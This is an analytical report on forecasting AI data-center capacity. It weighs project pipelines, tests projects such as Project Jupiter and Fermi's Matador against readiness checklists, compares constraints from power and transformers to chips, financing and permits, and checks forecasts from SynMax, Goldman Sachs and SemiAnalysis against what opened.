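"Active development" is a much looser category than construction, since a developer can be active for years without breaking ground, but it still excludes much of the proposed capacity. By June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues put U.S. large-load queues at over 1,000 GW in total. So for each gigawatt under active development, disclosed plans included about 2.5 GW and utility queues more than 7 GW, although the queues also include factories and other large users.

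Permits narrow the pipeline further. About 53% of Wood Mackenzie's projects had passed the permitting stage, but they made up only 32% of the capacity, or about 106 GW. On average, a project past permitting was therefore about two fifths the size of one that wasn't:

(0.32 ÷ 0.53) ÷ (0.68 ÷ 0.47) ≈ 0.42

Early-stage projects were larger in the Texas queue too.

Recent changes in the total are less reliable than the total itself. Wood Mackenzie reported that developers added 36 GW in the first quarter of 2026, 19% less than in the quarter before, and described this as part of a lasting slowdown. A fall of 19% implies that the previous quarter's figure was about 44 GW. But Wood Mackenzie had originally reported 25 GW for that quarter and raised the number as more projects came to light. Against the original figure, the first quarter of 2026 would have been an increase. If the 36 GW later grows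 by the same proportion, it will reach:

36 GW × (44 ÷ 25) ≈ 63 GW

That roughly matches the peak in the third quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie says the revision doesn't change the trend, and it may be right, since later revisions could be smaller. But the latest quarter in such a database will nearly always look low, because analysts haven't yet found all of that quarter's projects.

The 90 GW rise in the total between the two editions is also larger than the 36 GW of additions. The revision to the previous quarter explains about 19 GW of the 54 GW difference. Wood Mackenzie presumably found the remaining 35 GW or so in older projects, or changed what it counts. Treating the whole 90 GW as three months of new plans would overstate the pace by a factor of 2.5.

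New announcements are also a poor measure of construction. Semafor wrote that the American buildout was decelerating, partly because newly added capacity had slowed at the end of 2025. If that refers to additions to the pipeline, developers may have stopped looking for new sites so they could finish the ones they had. Wood Mackenzie gave this explanation, and such a shift would help delivery.

Wood Mackenzie charges $5,990 for the data behind one quarterly edition. Utilities and investors can afford to check how it classifies each project, but most people who read the headline total can't.

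### Weighting a pipeline by stage

A forecaster can assign a probability to each stage of development instead of judging hundreds of projects separately. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does this in its medium forecast for 2030, which assumes that 100% of capacity under construction will materialize, along with 75% of plans at an advanced stage and 10% of early plans (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026, *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*). This gives about 71 GW of peak data-center load in the United States in 2030, of which 49 GW is growth since 2024.

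Take an invented pipeline of 100 GW in which most of the capacity is at an early stage:

| Stage | Announced | Weight | Expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 15 GW | 100% | 15 GW |
| Advanced plans | 25 GW | 75% | 18.75 GW |
| Early plans | 60 GW | 10% | 6 GW |
| Total | 100 GW | | 39.75 GW |

The forecast depends most on how the forecaster separates early plans from advanced ones. Moving 10 GW from early to advanced adds 6.5 GW to the forecast, more than all 60 GW of early plans contributed. A developer can sometimes get a project counted as advanced with cheap paperwork, such as an option to buy land.

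The weights are also judgments, which Johnson and colleagues present as assumptions. If advanced plans were completed at only the 42% rate of American power plants with a signed connection agreement, the example would give 31.5 GW. That rate is probably too low for data centers with a customer, but 75% is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

The weights also don't show how much capacity will be ready in a particular year. Giving 100% to capacity under construction is reasonable for 2030, because even a badly delayed building should be finished by then. The same weight would have been wrong for Denton at the end of 2025, when most of the campus was still not ready even though it had crews, money and a customer. The 39.75 GW is also a measure of capacity, not power use, and a grid planner would have to reduce it again, since the data centers in ERCOT's study drew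 only half of the power they had requested.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) uses a simpler rule, based on more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021. Uptime, which advises data-center operators, expects half of them to be built and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that customers will actively use 25% of the planned power:

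0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

This calculation leaves out the power from campuses that are built but fall short of their plans. If those campuses reached half of their planned power on average, they would add 12.5%, for a total of 37.5%. On the invented pipeline that would be 37.5 GW, close to the result using EPRI's weights. Uptime's two assumptions alone don't produce its 25% figure, though that figure may still turn out to be right because many of the largest plans are far bigger than anything their developers have built.

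### A test for individual projects

Weights can't identify which projects will be built, so a lender or a utility needs a test for each site. Knuhtsen and colleagues propose that a project leaves the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following:

- Land: a purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement.
- Power: a defined solution, either a grid connection or on-site generation that the developer has procured.
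- Permits: approval to build and, for on-site generation, an air permit.

They add that ordering scarce equipment is crucial because it requires deposits. The test is easy to apply and would have excluded Data City and APR Energy's campus. But it doesn't require a customer. Fermi's Project Matador had all three in April 2026, but construction had stalled because the project had no tenant.

A fuller checklist should also cover customers and financing, and it should rank evidence by how hard it is to fake or reverse. Computers already drawing power are the strongest evidence. A working power supply comes next because a finished shell may wait years for one, as the Santa Clara buildings show. Construction ranks above a contract because it costs the developer more, and a binding contract with a customer that can pay ranks above a permit because it costs more to abandon. Letters of intent, connection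 requests and press releases come last, since a company can usually drop them at little cost.

The checklist is ordered by how strong each piece of evidence is. Strong evidence on one line doesn't make up for a gap on another, because a project needs nearly everything on the list before it can open. The table applies the checklist to Project Jupiter, Stargate's campus in New Mexico, and to the 600 MW at Matador for which Fermi announced a customer in November 2026.

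| Evidence, strongest first | Project Jupiter | Matador, first 600 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Computers drawing power | None | None |
| Working power supply | No gas; pipeline not approved | 86 MW of grid supply; turbines not yet in service |
| Building and cooling equipment | Structural work under way (July) | Cleared land, no data-center buildings (April) |
| Binding contract with a strong customer | Oracle, 18-year lease | Agreements with an unnamed hyperscaler |
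| Money and equipment orders | Developer backed by Blue Owl; fuel cells chosen | $200 million prepayment promised; some turbines delivered |
| Permits | Air permit under review (October) | Air permit granted (February) |
| Land | Site secured, but not the pipeline's route | Leased from Texas Tech |

Jupiter has the stronger customer and is further along in construction. Oracle reportedly has to pay rent even if the site has no power, so it has a strong incentive to finish the campus. Jupiter is therefore a fairly firm project with an unreliable date, and a forecaster should count its capacity by 2030 but leave most of it out of the 2027 total.

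Matador's first phase has cleared more of the early steps, but it is weaker evidence of future capacity. The customer's agreements were only weeks old in early December, and Fermi had already lost two other tenants. The next signs to look for are receipt of the prepayment and a foundation, which could be visible in satellite images within a few months.

Both projects pass the test, which requires meeting two of three criteria. Jupiter meets the criteria for land and power, and Matador meets all three. Jupiter meets the power criterion only because its developer has chosen a type of generator, and the test doesn't cover whether fuel can reach the site. "A defined power solution" should therefore mean equipment, fuel and a connection that will all be ready by the date in the forecast.

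EPRI's weights give an odd result when someone applies them to Matador alone. Counting the 600 MW as an advanced plan and the rest of the announced 17 GW as an early one gives:

- First phase: 0.6 GW × 75% = 0.45 GW
- Remainder: 16.4 GW × 10% = 1.64 GW

The part of the Matador campus with no customer adds more than three times as much to this forecast as the part that has one. At a 10% weight, a developer could raise the forecast by another gigawatt by announcing 10 GW more. That weight makes sense for a large group of separate projects, some of which will succeed, but Matador's later phases share an owner, a site and a reputation with lenders. If the first phase fails, the rest will probably fail too.

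SemiAnalysis avoids this problem by leaving low-probability data centers out of its timelines. That is sensible for the next year or two, when a project that hasn't started has almost no chance of finishing, but it would make a forecast for 2030 too low. A hundred unrelated 1 GW projects, each with a 10% chance of success, should produce about 10 GW in total, yet a forecaster who judged them one at a time would leave them all out.

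## Power, chips, money or demand: what holds delivery back

A tracker can show what one site still lacks, but a forecast for the whole industry depends on which shortage limits total capacity, and executives, researchers and investors disagree about which one does. A constraint is *binding* for a given date if relieving it alone would bring more capacity online by that date. A shortage can be expensive and much discussed without being binding.

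Suppose a site will have its building in March 2027, its chips in June 2027 and its grid connection in January 2029. Gas engines that can start in September 2027 would let it open 16 months sooner, while earlier chips or a cheaper loan would make no difference. Once the engines are on order, the opening date depends on their delivery rather than on the grid connection.

The scarcest input similarly limits the industry's total. If companies can power 15 GW of new computers in a year, pay for 18 GW and buy chips for 20 GW, they will install 15 GW. Doubling the power supply would raise the total only to 18 GW, because money would then be the limit. Economists call the value of one more unit of an input its *shadow price*, which is zero if some of the input is left over. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026) applies a shadow price to the turbines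 and transformers that new power plants need.

What limits delivery also depends on the year. Capacity in 2027 will come mostly from buildings already under way, so a power line approved today can't add to it, though a late switchboard can still reduce it. By 2030, new lines, turbine factories and memory plants could all matter. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that most projects due in 2027 are already progressing and that permitting risk falls mainly on those due in 2028 or later.

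### Power and electrical equipment

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the best-known case for power as the constraint in a podcast interview in November 2025. He said that Microsoft's problem was a shortage of finished buildings with power, not of chips, and that it risked having chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. CoreWeave's chief executive complained of the same shortage that month.

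Nadella's remark is good evidence that chips weren't limiting Microsoft at the time, but weaker evidence that electricity was. A powered building requires construction as well as an electricity supply, and Microsoft lacked some of these buildings because it had underestimated demand and frozen work on campuses that already had power.

The waits for equipment are long whatever Microsoft's reasons were:

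| Item | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most critical electrical equipment | Over 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Circuit breakers for Santa Clara's utility | 1.7 to 3.4 years | Silicon Valley Power |
| Large power transformers | 3 to 5 years | Liu and Mays |
| Main product lines of GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | Booked for 3 to 4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Combined-cycle gas turbines | 7 years | Cleanview |
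| Grid connection in several large cities | 7 to 10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

A single part can delay a whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite the bushings (insulated terminals) for one manufacturer's tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage. Suppliers quote lead times of three to five years for these bushings. New factories will take time to help. For example, a plant that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 won't open until 2028.

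Large buyers avoid some equipment delays by ordering while they are still planning a site, buying from Chinese manufacturers, or using prefabricated units. They also prepay for places in the queue, which shuts out developers with less money. If a project fails, the manufacturer gives its place to the next buyer. So where equipment supply is the limiting factor, one cancelled project may hardly change the total capacity the industry delivers.

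Epoch AI has argued that power is a cost AI companies can overcome, because electricity is a small part of what a data center costs and they can pay extra to get it sooner. Its own cost estimates support this. A site with 1 GW of IT power, a PUE of 1.3 and an average draw of 70% would use:

1 GW × 1.3 × 0.7 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8 TWh a year

At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $480 million a year. Spreading the $26 billion of servers and networks over five years and the $12 billion of land, buildings and utility works over fifteen adds another $6 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the site's yearly cost by only about 7%. A company with a customer waiting would usually pay that to avoid waiting several years for a grid connection.

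But a willingness to pay doesn't create more turbines. In Liu and Mays's model, power plants for the grid and plants at data centers draw on the same limited supply of equipment:

grid plants + on-site plants ≤ equipment available

If that is right, a data center that buys its own turbine gets power sooner partly by making someone else wait. The region run by PJM has little capacity to spare. Its auction for 2027–28 secured 6.6 GW less than its reliability requirement. Large users added more than 5 GW to demand in that auction, nearly all of it from data centers.

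The model probably overstates the problem for data centers. Liu and Mays set their equipment limit to match PJM's shortfall instead of measuring what factories can produce, and they assume a single type of power plant. Developers have also turned to gas engines and fuel cells, which come from other factories. These still need fuel and permits, as Project Jupiter's missing gas pipeline shows. Power clearly limits construction at many sites, but for the richest companies it seems to add costs and delays more than it limits how much they can build over several years.

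### Chips and the London Economics check

Developers can use gas engines in place of a grid connection, but they have no substitute for AI chips. Two steps in making these chips are hard to expand. Most AI processors need stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in volume. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026. The memory then has to be joined closely to the processor, a step called *advanced packaging*, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of that work.

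The consultancy London Economics used chip supply in 2025 to test American forecasts of electricity demand. It found that the data centers in those forecasts would need about 90% of the world's additional chips through 2030, although the United States accounts for less than half of world demand. With a share of at most 50%, the country could fill this much of the forecast growth:

50% ÷ 90% ≈ 56%

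So at least 44% of the forecast growth would have no chips. The check is useful because it doesn't require judging individual projects, but it relies on a forecast of chip output, and chip spending has risen a lot since then.

Spending gives a rough way to update it. Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* puts the hyperscalers' capital spending at more than $700 billion. If all of this went to AI data centers at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, it would buy:

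- $700 billion ÷ $38 billion ≈ 18 GW of IT power
- 18 GW × 1.3 ≈ 24 GW of facility power

Some of the money goes to ordinary servers and to buildings that will open later, while neoclouds and Chinese companies buy chips as well, so 24 GW is only a guide to one year's purchases worldwide. Three American forecasts or counts look very different beside it:

| Forecast or count | Implied yearly growth | Compared with 24 GW |
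|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's unadjusted forecast for 2029, Texas only | About 64 GW | 2.7 times |
| SemiAnalysis's 60 GW under construction worldwide, finished over two to three years | 20 to 30 GW | About the same |
| EPRI's medium forecast for the United States, 2024 to 2030 | About 8 GW | One third |

The Texas forecast fails the check by a wide margin, even if chip purchases double and some of its growth comes from factories. ERCOT also thought it was too high. EPRI's forecast passes easily. The middle row suggests that chip output would have to keep growing to fill the buildings now under construction if they all opened on time. Chips could then start to limit delivery in 2027 or 2028, partly because powered buildings would no longer be scarce.

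### Money

Investors became much more nervous about neoclouds in October 2026. CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in a week, and some of its bonds traded at distressed prices, meaning investors saw a serious risk of default. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, takes these figures from the Financial Times and adds that SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate, and Firmus, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, had postponed or suspended plans to list their shares.

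Nscale's West Virginia site is the clearest case of a project that has a customer but not the money. On 25 August 2026, Nscale signed four agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), Nscale had no binding commitments for the financing it would need, and Anthropic's payments depend on delivery. Nscale therefore has to pay for the site first. 정 reports that Anthropic might be able to end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money or misses its delivery deadlines.

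An anchor tenant's contract normally reassures lenders, but this one is a weaker basis for borrowing because the tenant may leave if lenders don't provide the financing. Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). It already had $5.5 billion of debt (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*).

In early December Nscale postponed its listing until 2027. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) reports that the company needs to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity, and that nervous investors and construction problems in Britain and Norway were among the reasons for the postponement. Delays at existing sites had made it harder to raise money for new ones. A shortage of power at Loughton may therefore contribute to a shortage of money in West Virginia, although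 a list of causes would count the two separately.

Money may not be what limits the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the organisation's August case study of Anthropic showed that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing for the leading AI companies. The study predates the October stress, but Anthropic was reportedly discussing a second deal with Nscale that month, for 460 MW and about $45 billion. CoreWeave can also draw on its customers' advance payments.

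The hyperscalers are also starting to need outside money. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But they can still borrow far more easily than Nscale, so in 2027 and 2028 money looks like a constraint mainly for neoclouds and for developers without a strong tenant. If those companies fail, richer ones may take over some of their sites, as happened with the leases Microsoft dropped in 2025, but a change of owner during construction would delay delivery.

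### Demand

In autumn 2026 there was little sign that computers with power were standing idle or that the price of renting them was falling, as would happen if weak demand were holding delivery back. Microsoft still had more demand than it could serve, and the main American data-center markets had almost no vacant space. Anthropic had acknowledged that heavy use of Claude caused "inevitable strain" at busy times, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

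The worry is that a few customers stand behind many of the contracts. Nscale reported $103.4 billion of customer commitments at the end of August, roughly 370 times its annualized revenue. Rijo puts the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts at up to $88.4 billion of this:

$88.4 billion ÷ $103.4 billion ≈ 85%

Adding up the backlogs of different companies can also count the same demand twice. If an AI company rents computers from Microsoft and Microsoft rents them from a neocloud, both suppliers will report a signed contract, although the same users ultimately pay for both. OpenAI has reportedly committed to spending about 15 times its annual revenue. If it or Anthropic grew more slowly than planned, several suppliers could lose business at once, including some that appear to have different customers.

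It can be hard to tell why a customer turns down data-center capacity. Microsoft gave up its letter of intent for Nscale's West Virginia campus during the summer, Channel Insider reports, and Google also passed on the capacity before Anthropic took it, according to TechFeed. Microsoft and Google, two of the world's largest buyers, may have needed less computing than Anthropic did, or they may have had more doubts about Nscale.

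Outside the main markets, weak demand can stop a project earlier. Microsoft and G42, the company building Abu Dhabi's campus, planned a $1 billion geothermal-powered data center in Kenya. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the project was delayed in May 2026, after talks broke down over whether the government would guarantee payments for capacity. The companies evidently didn't expect enough business without that guarantee.

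Current demand isn't holding back the computers due in 2027. Expected demand matters more for those due in 2029, because lenders and customers are deciding now which projects to start.

### Labour and permission to build

Electricians matter more than most other tradespeople because the electrical and cooling work often takes longer than constructing the building, as it did at Vineland. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe companies paying inflated wages and housing workers on site at Abilene, and turning to prefabricated equipment so that the next site needs fewer skilled workers. Abilene opened only a month or two late, so a rich developer can evidently overcome a local shortage by spending more. But an electrician who moves to Abilene leaves another site, so high wages add less capacity nationally than they do at one campus.

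Opposition to data centers has grown quickly, and several organizations count the projects it affects. The Financial Times reported on 18 October 2026 that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval so far that year, citing a regulatory-information company that 정 calls 레그레이어 in Korean. The figure is an estimate that combines three outcomes and several causes, including power shortages, so it isn't a count of cancellations or of local refusals.

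Other counts use different definitions. Data Center Watch, a research initiative that tracks opposition, supplied figures for the first quarter of 2026 to Fortune (2026) and for the second to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The law firm BCLP and the financial company Baird, which Utility Dive cites, give narrower counts of cancellations:

| Source of count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Value |
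|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 2026 to mid-October | Large projects delayed, withdrawn or refused | At least 47 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Delayed or cancelled | At least 75 | Over $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 45 | $68 billion |
| BCLP | January to March 2026 | Cancelled after local opposition | At least 20 | $42 billion |
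| Baird | All of 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Not given |

Data Center Watch counted 120 projects in half a year, more than twice the 47 that the Financial Times counted over a longer period. Much of the difference is probably because the Financial Times included only large projects. Data Center Watch's count fell from 75 in one quarter to 45 in the next, which could mean that opposition had less effect in spring or that more developers withdrew quietly.

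BCLP gives the power as well as the value, which helps in reading the other sums:

$42 billion ÷ 3.5 GW = $12 billion per gigawatt

This equals Epoch AI's estimate for land, buildings and utility works, excluding chips. If Data Center Watch values projects the same way, its $130 billion represents about 11 GW, much of it only delayed.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that nearly all the blocked projects existed only as plans. Local votes don't always stop more advanced projects. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, where OpenAI is to have a Stargate campus, had voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. So for capacity due in 2026 or 2027, local opposition mostly adds months and costs to projects that would probably open anyway.

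In September 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state to stop issuing new environmental permits to data centers until its grid and water agencies finish their audits. The August pause on grid connections had spared sites that generate their own power, but the new order covers them too, according to *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026). The order therefore blocks the usual way to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which is to generate power on site. It may also affect sites on the grid, through the permits for their backup generators.

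Chevron's Project Kilby, near Pecos, is one of the sites affected by the state's freeze. It is due to power a Microsoft data center with about 2.67 GW of gas turbines under a 20-year contract. The final investment decision could slip from the end of 2026 into 2027, but Chevron has begun early earthworks and still expects first power in 2028. Kilby may lose no time if the state lifts the freeze soon after the audits. If the freeze lasted through 2027, permission would become the binding constraint for many Texas projects due in 2028 and 2029.

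### The immediate cause in each case

The table gives the most immediate known cause of trouble in twelve of the cases described so far. It names the company responsible where that company is the only source of the explanation.

| Case | Immediate cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, last two buildings | Not established | Unknown |
| Project Jupiter | No approved gas pipeline or air permit | Permission, fuel |
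| Project Matador | No lasting tenant before November 2026 | Demand, then money |
| Microsoft's own sites, 2025 | Microsoft expected to need less capacity | Expected demand |
| Loughton | No adequate grid supply until the 2030s | Power |
| Childress, Horizon 1 | Equipment shortage, according to IREN | Equipment |
| Denton | Redesign, permits, late equipment and weather | Construction |
| Vineland | Late suppliers, then no permits for its power plant | Equipment, then permission |
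| Santa Clara | Too little capacity in the city's grid | Power |
| 17 large loads in Texas | State paused approvals to energize | Permission |
| Stargate UK | Energy costs and regulation, according to OpenAI | Cost of power |
| EU gigafactories | New law needed before the call could open | Permission, then money |

In half of these cases, the developer couldn't get electricity it was allowed to use at a price it would accept. Chips weren't the main cause of delay in any of the cases. This supports the view that power, including permits and fuel, has been the most common obstacle at individual sites in 2025 and 2026.

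The cases can't establish that power limits total capacity, because they are well-documented failures rather than a random sample of projects. Disputes over pipelines and air permits leave public records, and listed companies have to explain their delays to investors, but chip makers decide privately which customers to supply. A chip shortage would also lead companies to order fewer buildings or fill them more slowly, rather than finish them late, so it wouldn't appear among these cases.

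The immediate cause of a delay may not be the binding constraint either. At Vineland, one problem followed another, so solving any single one might have saved only a few weeks. A better test would compare the dates on which every project due in a given year, including those that opened on time, had its power, building, chips, money and permits. The commercial trackers may have enough data for this comparison, but none has published one.

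## How much new capacity to expect: what past forecasts got right and wrong

Forecasters can test their methods by comparing a *snapshot* (a tracker's list of projects on a given date) with a count of what opened afterwards. They don't need to settle which constraint is binding to do this. Few firms have published such a test, and the most detailed one comes from a company that sells forecasts.

### Half the list was late, and half the new capacity wasn't on it

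SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* compares a snapshot of projects from 8 September 2025 with what later came online. The snapshot listed 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, that were due by 30 June 2026 according to Industrial Info Resources (IIR), a market-intelligence firm that works with SynMax. About 5.5 GW of this opened on time. But about 10 GW came online in all, including 5.3 GW from projects that weren't in the snapshot.

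The list therefore had two large errors that mostly offset each other, because listed projects were delayed while unlisted ones opened. Taking the listed dates at face value would have given a forecast of 11 GW, which was only 10% more than arrived but wrong about where half of it would be. That is accurate enough for a national total, but it doesn't help a utility that has prepared a substation for a delayed project if another project opens two states away.

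The published parts don't quite fit together, since 5.5 GW and 5.3 GW make 10.8 GW. Rounding explains most of the difference.

A large data center usually takes at least 12 months to build, so nearly all of the 5.3 GW from unlisted projects must already have been under construction in September 2025. A better search would have found much of it, and SynMax reports that its satellite monitoring eventually detected most of these projects.

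SynMax also tested whether it could tell which dates were unrealistic. It estimates an earliest, a median and a latest completion date for each project, based on how long past projects took after clearing land or putting up their first structures. It then compared the promised dates with these estimates:

| Promised date | Projects | Capacity | Capacity that missed the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% |
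| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% |
| Anywhere before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% |

The first two rows should add up to the third but contain only 51 of its 100 projects, perhaps because SynMax applied a 90-day window. In the first row, which is the most useful, only one project, a 30 MW facility, opened on the promised date.

The other 68 projects, with 3.5 GW, had promised dates no earlier than SynMax's median. The totals imply how much of that was on time:

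5.5 GW − (7.5 GW − 5.2 GW) = 3.2 GW

That is about 90%, so developers who allow enough time usually do meet their dates.

SynMax doesn't give the total that its own estimates would have produced in September 2025, so the test is good evidence that SynMax can spot impossible dates but doesn't establish that its forecast of new capacity was accurate. The test also measures when construction finished, which can be well before the power comes on. SynMax argues that the two usually happen close together, and it now flies thermal drones over some sites to check. The empty buildings in Santa Clara are exceptions, and any building like them would count towards the 10 GW.

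### How often projects slip, and by how much

Sightline's slip rate for 2025 was lower, at 26% of capacity, and Wang adds that another 10% of projects moved their dates without much notice. Semafor and Latitude Media instead report the figure as 26% of 110 projects. The two measures would differ if the late projects were unusually large. If the 10% is separate from the 26%, more than a third of the projects missed their original dates.

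Historically, 72% of American data centers due to open within the next four quarters opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). It uses data from Aterio, the firm that examined IREN's and Nebius's sites.

| Source | What it tested | Missed the date |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Large projects due worldwide in 2025 | 26%, plus 10% with quietly changed dates |
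| Goldman Sachs | American data centers due within a year | 28% |
| SynMax | Projects due between September 2025 and June 2026 | 50% of capacity |

SynMax's rate is much higher even though its projects were due within ten months. One reason may be that it counts capacity rather than projects, and large projects seem to slip more often than small ones. Delays may also have become more common. Goldman Sachs expects them to increase, assuming that only about 60% of the capacity due in the next year will arrive on time, and about 50% over the next two years.

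The length of the delay is more consistent. Dates that fell before SynMax's median slipped by 192 days on average, and ERCOT found that large loads in Texas entered service about 220 days late. The two figures are similar even though they cover different projects and years, so six or seven months is a reasonable default. SynMax's average could still rise because some of its late projects may not have opened yet.

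### Trackers disagree about 2025

A forecaster also needs to know how much opened last year, and the trackers don't agree on that either:

| Source | New capacity in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, via Axios | Nearly 6 GW | Large sites worldwide, announced since 2024 |
| Goldman Sachs | 8.5 GW | Data centers in the United States |
| Jefferies | 8.9 GW | Data centers, apparently worldwide |
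| 451 Research | About 13 GW | Growth in US grid power supplied, including cryptocurrency mines |

The Jefferies figure comes from BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. If both it and the Goldman Sachs figure were right, the whole world outside the United States would have added only 0.4 GW, which is hard to believe. Jefferies probably missed some capacity or used a stricter definition of "operational". The last row follows from a report by S&P Global that the power supplied rose by 25% to 64.4 GW:

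64.4 GW − 64.4 GW ÷ 1.25 ≈ 12.9 GW

Cryptocurrency mines account for some of that growth, and so do data centers that opened earlier and filled up during 2025.

Sources disagree about opening dates even for a single site. For the first two buildings at Abilene, SynMax cites an opening date of 30 September 2025 from Crusoe and one of 31 July from IIR, while Epoch AI dates the second building to December. A count for the third quarter of 2025 could therefore include one building or two. The capacity counted for each building could also differ, since IIR lists 120 MW and Epoch AI lists 103 MW of IT power.

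Site estimates from satellite images are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that a building's real cooling capacity can be twice or half its model's estimate, depending on fan speed. The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch knew the true figure, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had some other reference.

A count that covers only some markets can even fall while new capacity nationwide rises. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) notes that CBRE's count of capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 GW to 6 GW during 2025. Many of the biggest AI campuses, such as Abilene, lie outside those markets. In Goldman Sachs's national figures, new capacity rose from 6.4 GW in 2024 to 8.5 GW in 2025.

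### 14 GW or 21 GW in 2026

SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* disputes two forecasts of 21 GW for the United States in 2026, one from IIR and the other from SemiAnalysis. The SemiAnalysis forecast, in *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), rises to 84 GW in 2030.

In July, SynMax wrote that about 2 GW of the 21 GW hadn't cleared land yet. Several more gigawatts would have to open before SynMax's median dates. SynMax said the 21 GW figure could be right only if it was missing projects, and that it saw no evidence of this. There is reason for caution, because in its own accuracy test, half of the capacity that opened by June had been missing from the September list. SynMax says it now monitors over 90% of American projects, so it may miss less.

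Goldman Sachs is close to SynMax, at 13.6 GW. It calls this capacity "scheduled", but its arithmetic suggests that it has already applied its discount for delays. It gives 2.2 GW for the first quarter and 11.5 GW, after discounting, for the other three:

- With the discount: 2.2 + 11.5 = 13.7 GW
- Without it: 2.2 + 11.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 21.4 GW

The undiscounted total almost matches IIR's 21 GW, so much of the gap between the forecasts may come from how far each firm trusts the published schedules. That can't explain SemiAnalysis's number, because SemiAnalysis also rejects those schedules.

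The two firms might also be measuring different things, one IT power and the other facility power. At a PUE of 1.3, 16 GW of IT power is 20.8 GW of facility power, which would explain nearly all of the difference between their figures.

The actual figures available for 2026 favour the lower forecasts. After 2.2 GW in the first quarter, the country would need this much in each of the other three:

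- For 14 GW: (14 − 2.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.9 GW
- For 21 GW: (21 − 2.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3 GW

The quarterly average in 2025 was 2.1 GW. SynMax's 10 GW between early September and the end of June is about 3.1 GW a quarter, so an increase to 3.9 GW would be plausible, while 6.3 GW would be twice the recent pace.

SemiAnalysis defends its 2026 forecast partly by pointing to the small revisions that Knuhtsen and colleagues reported in June. A revision measures how much a firm changed its forecast, not how far the forecast was from what happened. A firm that leaves out the same projects every month, or measures power differently from everyone else, can be wrong by the same amount all year. Small revisions to the total can also hide larger revisions at individual sites.

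SynMax has also kept its forecast range unchanged since January. The two forecasts are 5 to 7 GW apart, so at least one is wrong unless they count different things. SemiAnalysis could settle the matter by publishing its June list of projects so that others can check which ones opened.

SynMax's explanation has changed more than its forecast. In July it wrote that the bottleneck was getting to construction. By September, SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* identified advanced chip packaging as the constraint in 2026. A packaging shortage would leave finished buildings without chips, but it wouldn't directly reduce the number of finished buildings, which is what SynMax measures.

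### Later years, and errors in both directions

The forecasts diverge much more after 2026. Goldman Sachs expects 36.3 GW in the United States in 2027, more than four times the 2025 figure. The 2027 number is probably also discounted, because Goldman's electricity demand forecast uses all of it. At a 50% discount, the underlying schedule would be about 73 GW. SynMax counted just under 35 GW of projects that had cleared land since April 2025, and it treats this as a ceiling for 2025 through 2027 combined.

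Forecasts of capacity growth through 2030 differ severalfold. Kostov (2026), in *Latest BloombergNEF US data center capacity forecast*, reports a BloombergNEF forecast of 118 GW installed in the United States in 2030. Goldman Sachs's figures imply about 45 GW at the end of 2025, so reaching BloombergNEF's figure would require growth of roughly 15 GW a year. SemiAnalysis's forecast additions would average more than 50 GW a year if they rose steadily from 21 GW to 84 GW. JLL's outlook, as summarised by Area Development, is for nearly 100 GW to be added worldwide between 2026 and 2030, or about 20 GW a year.

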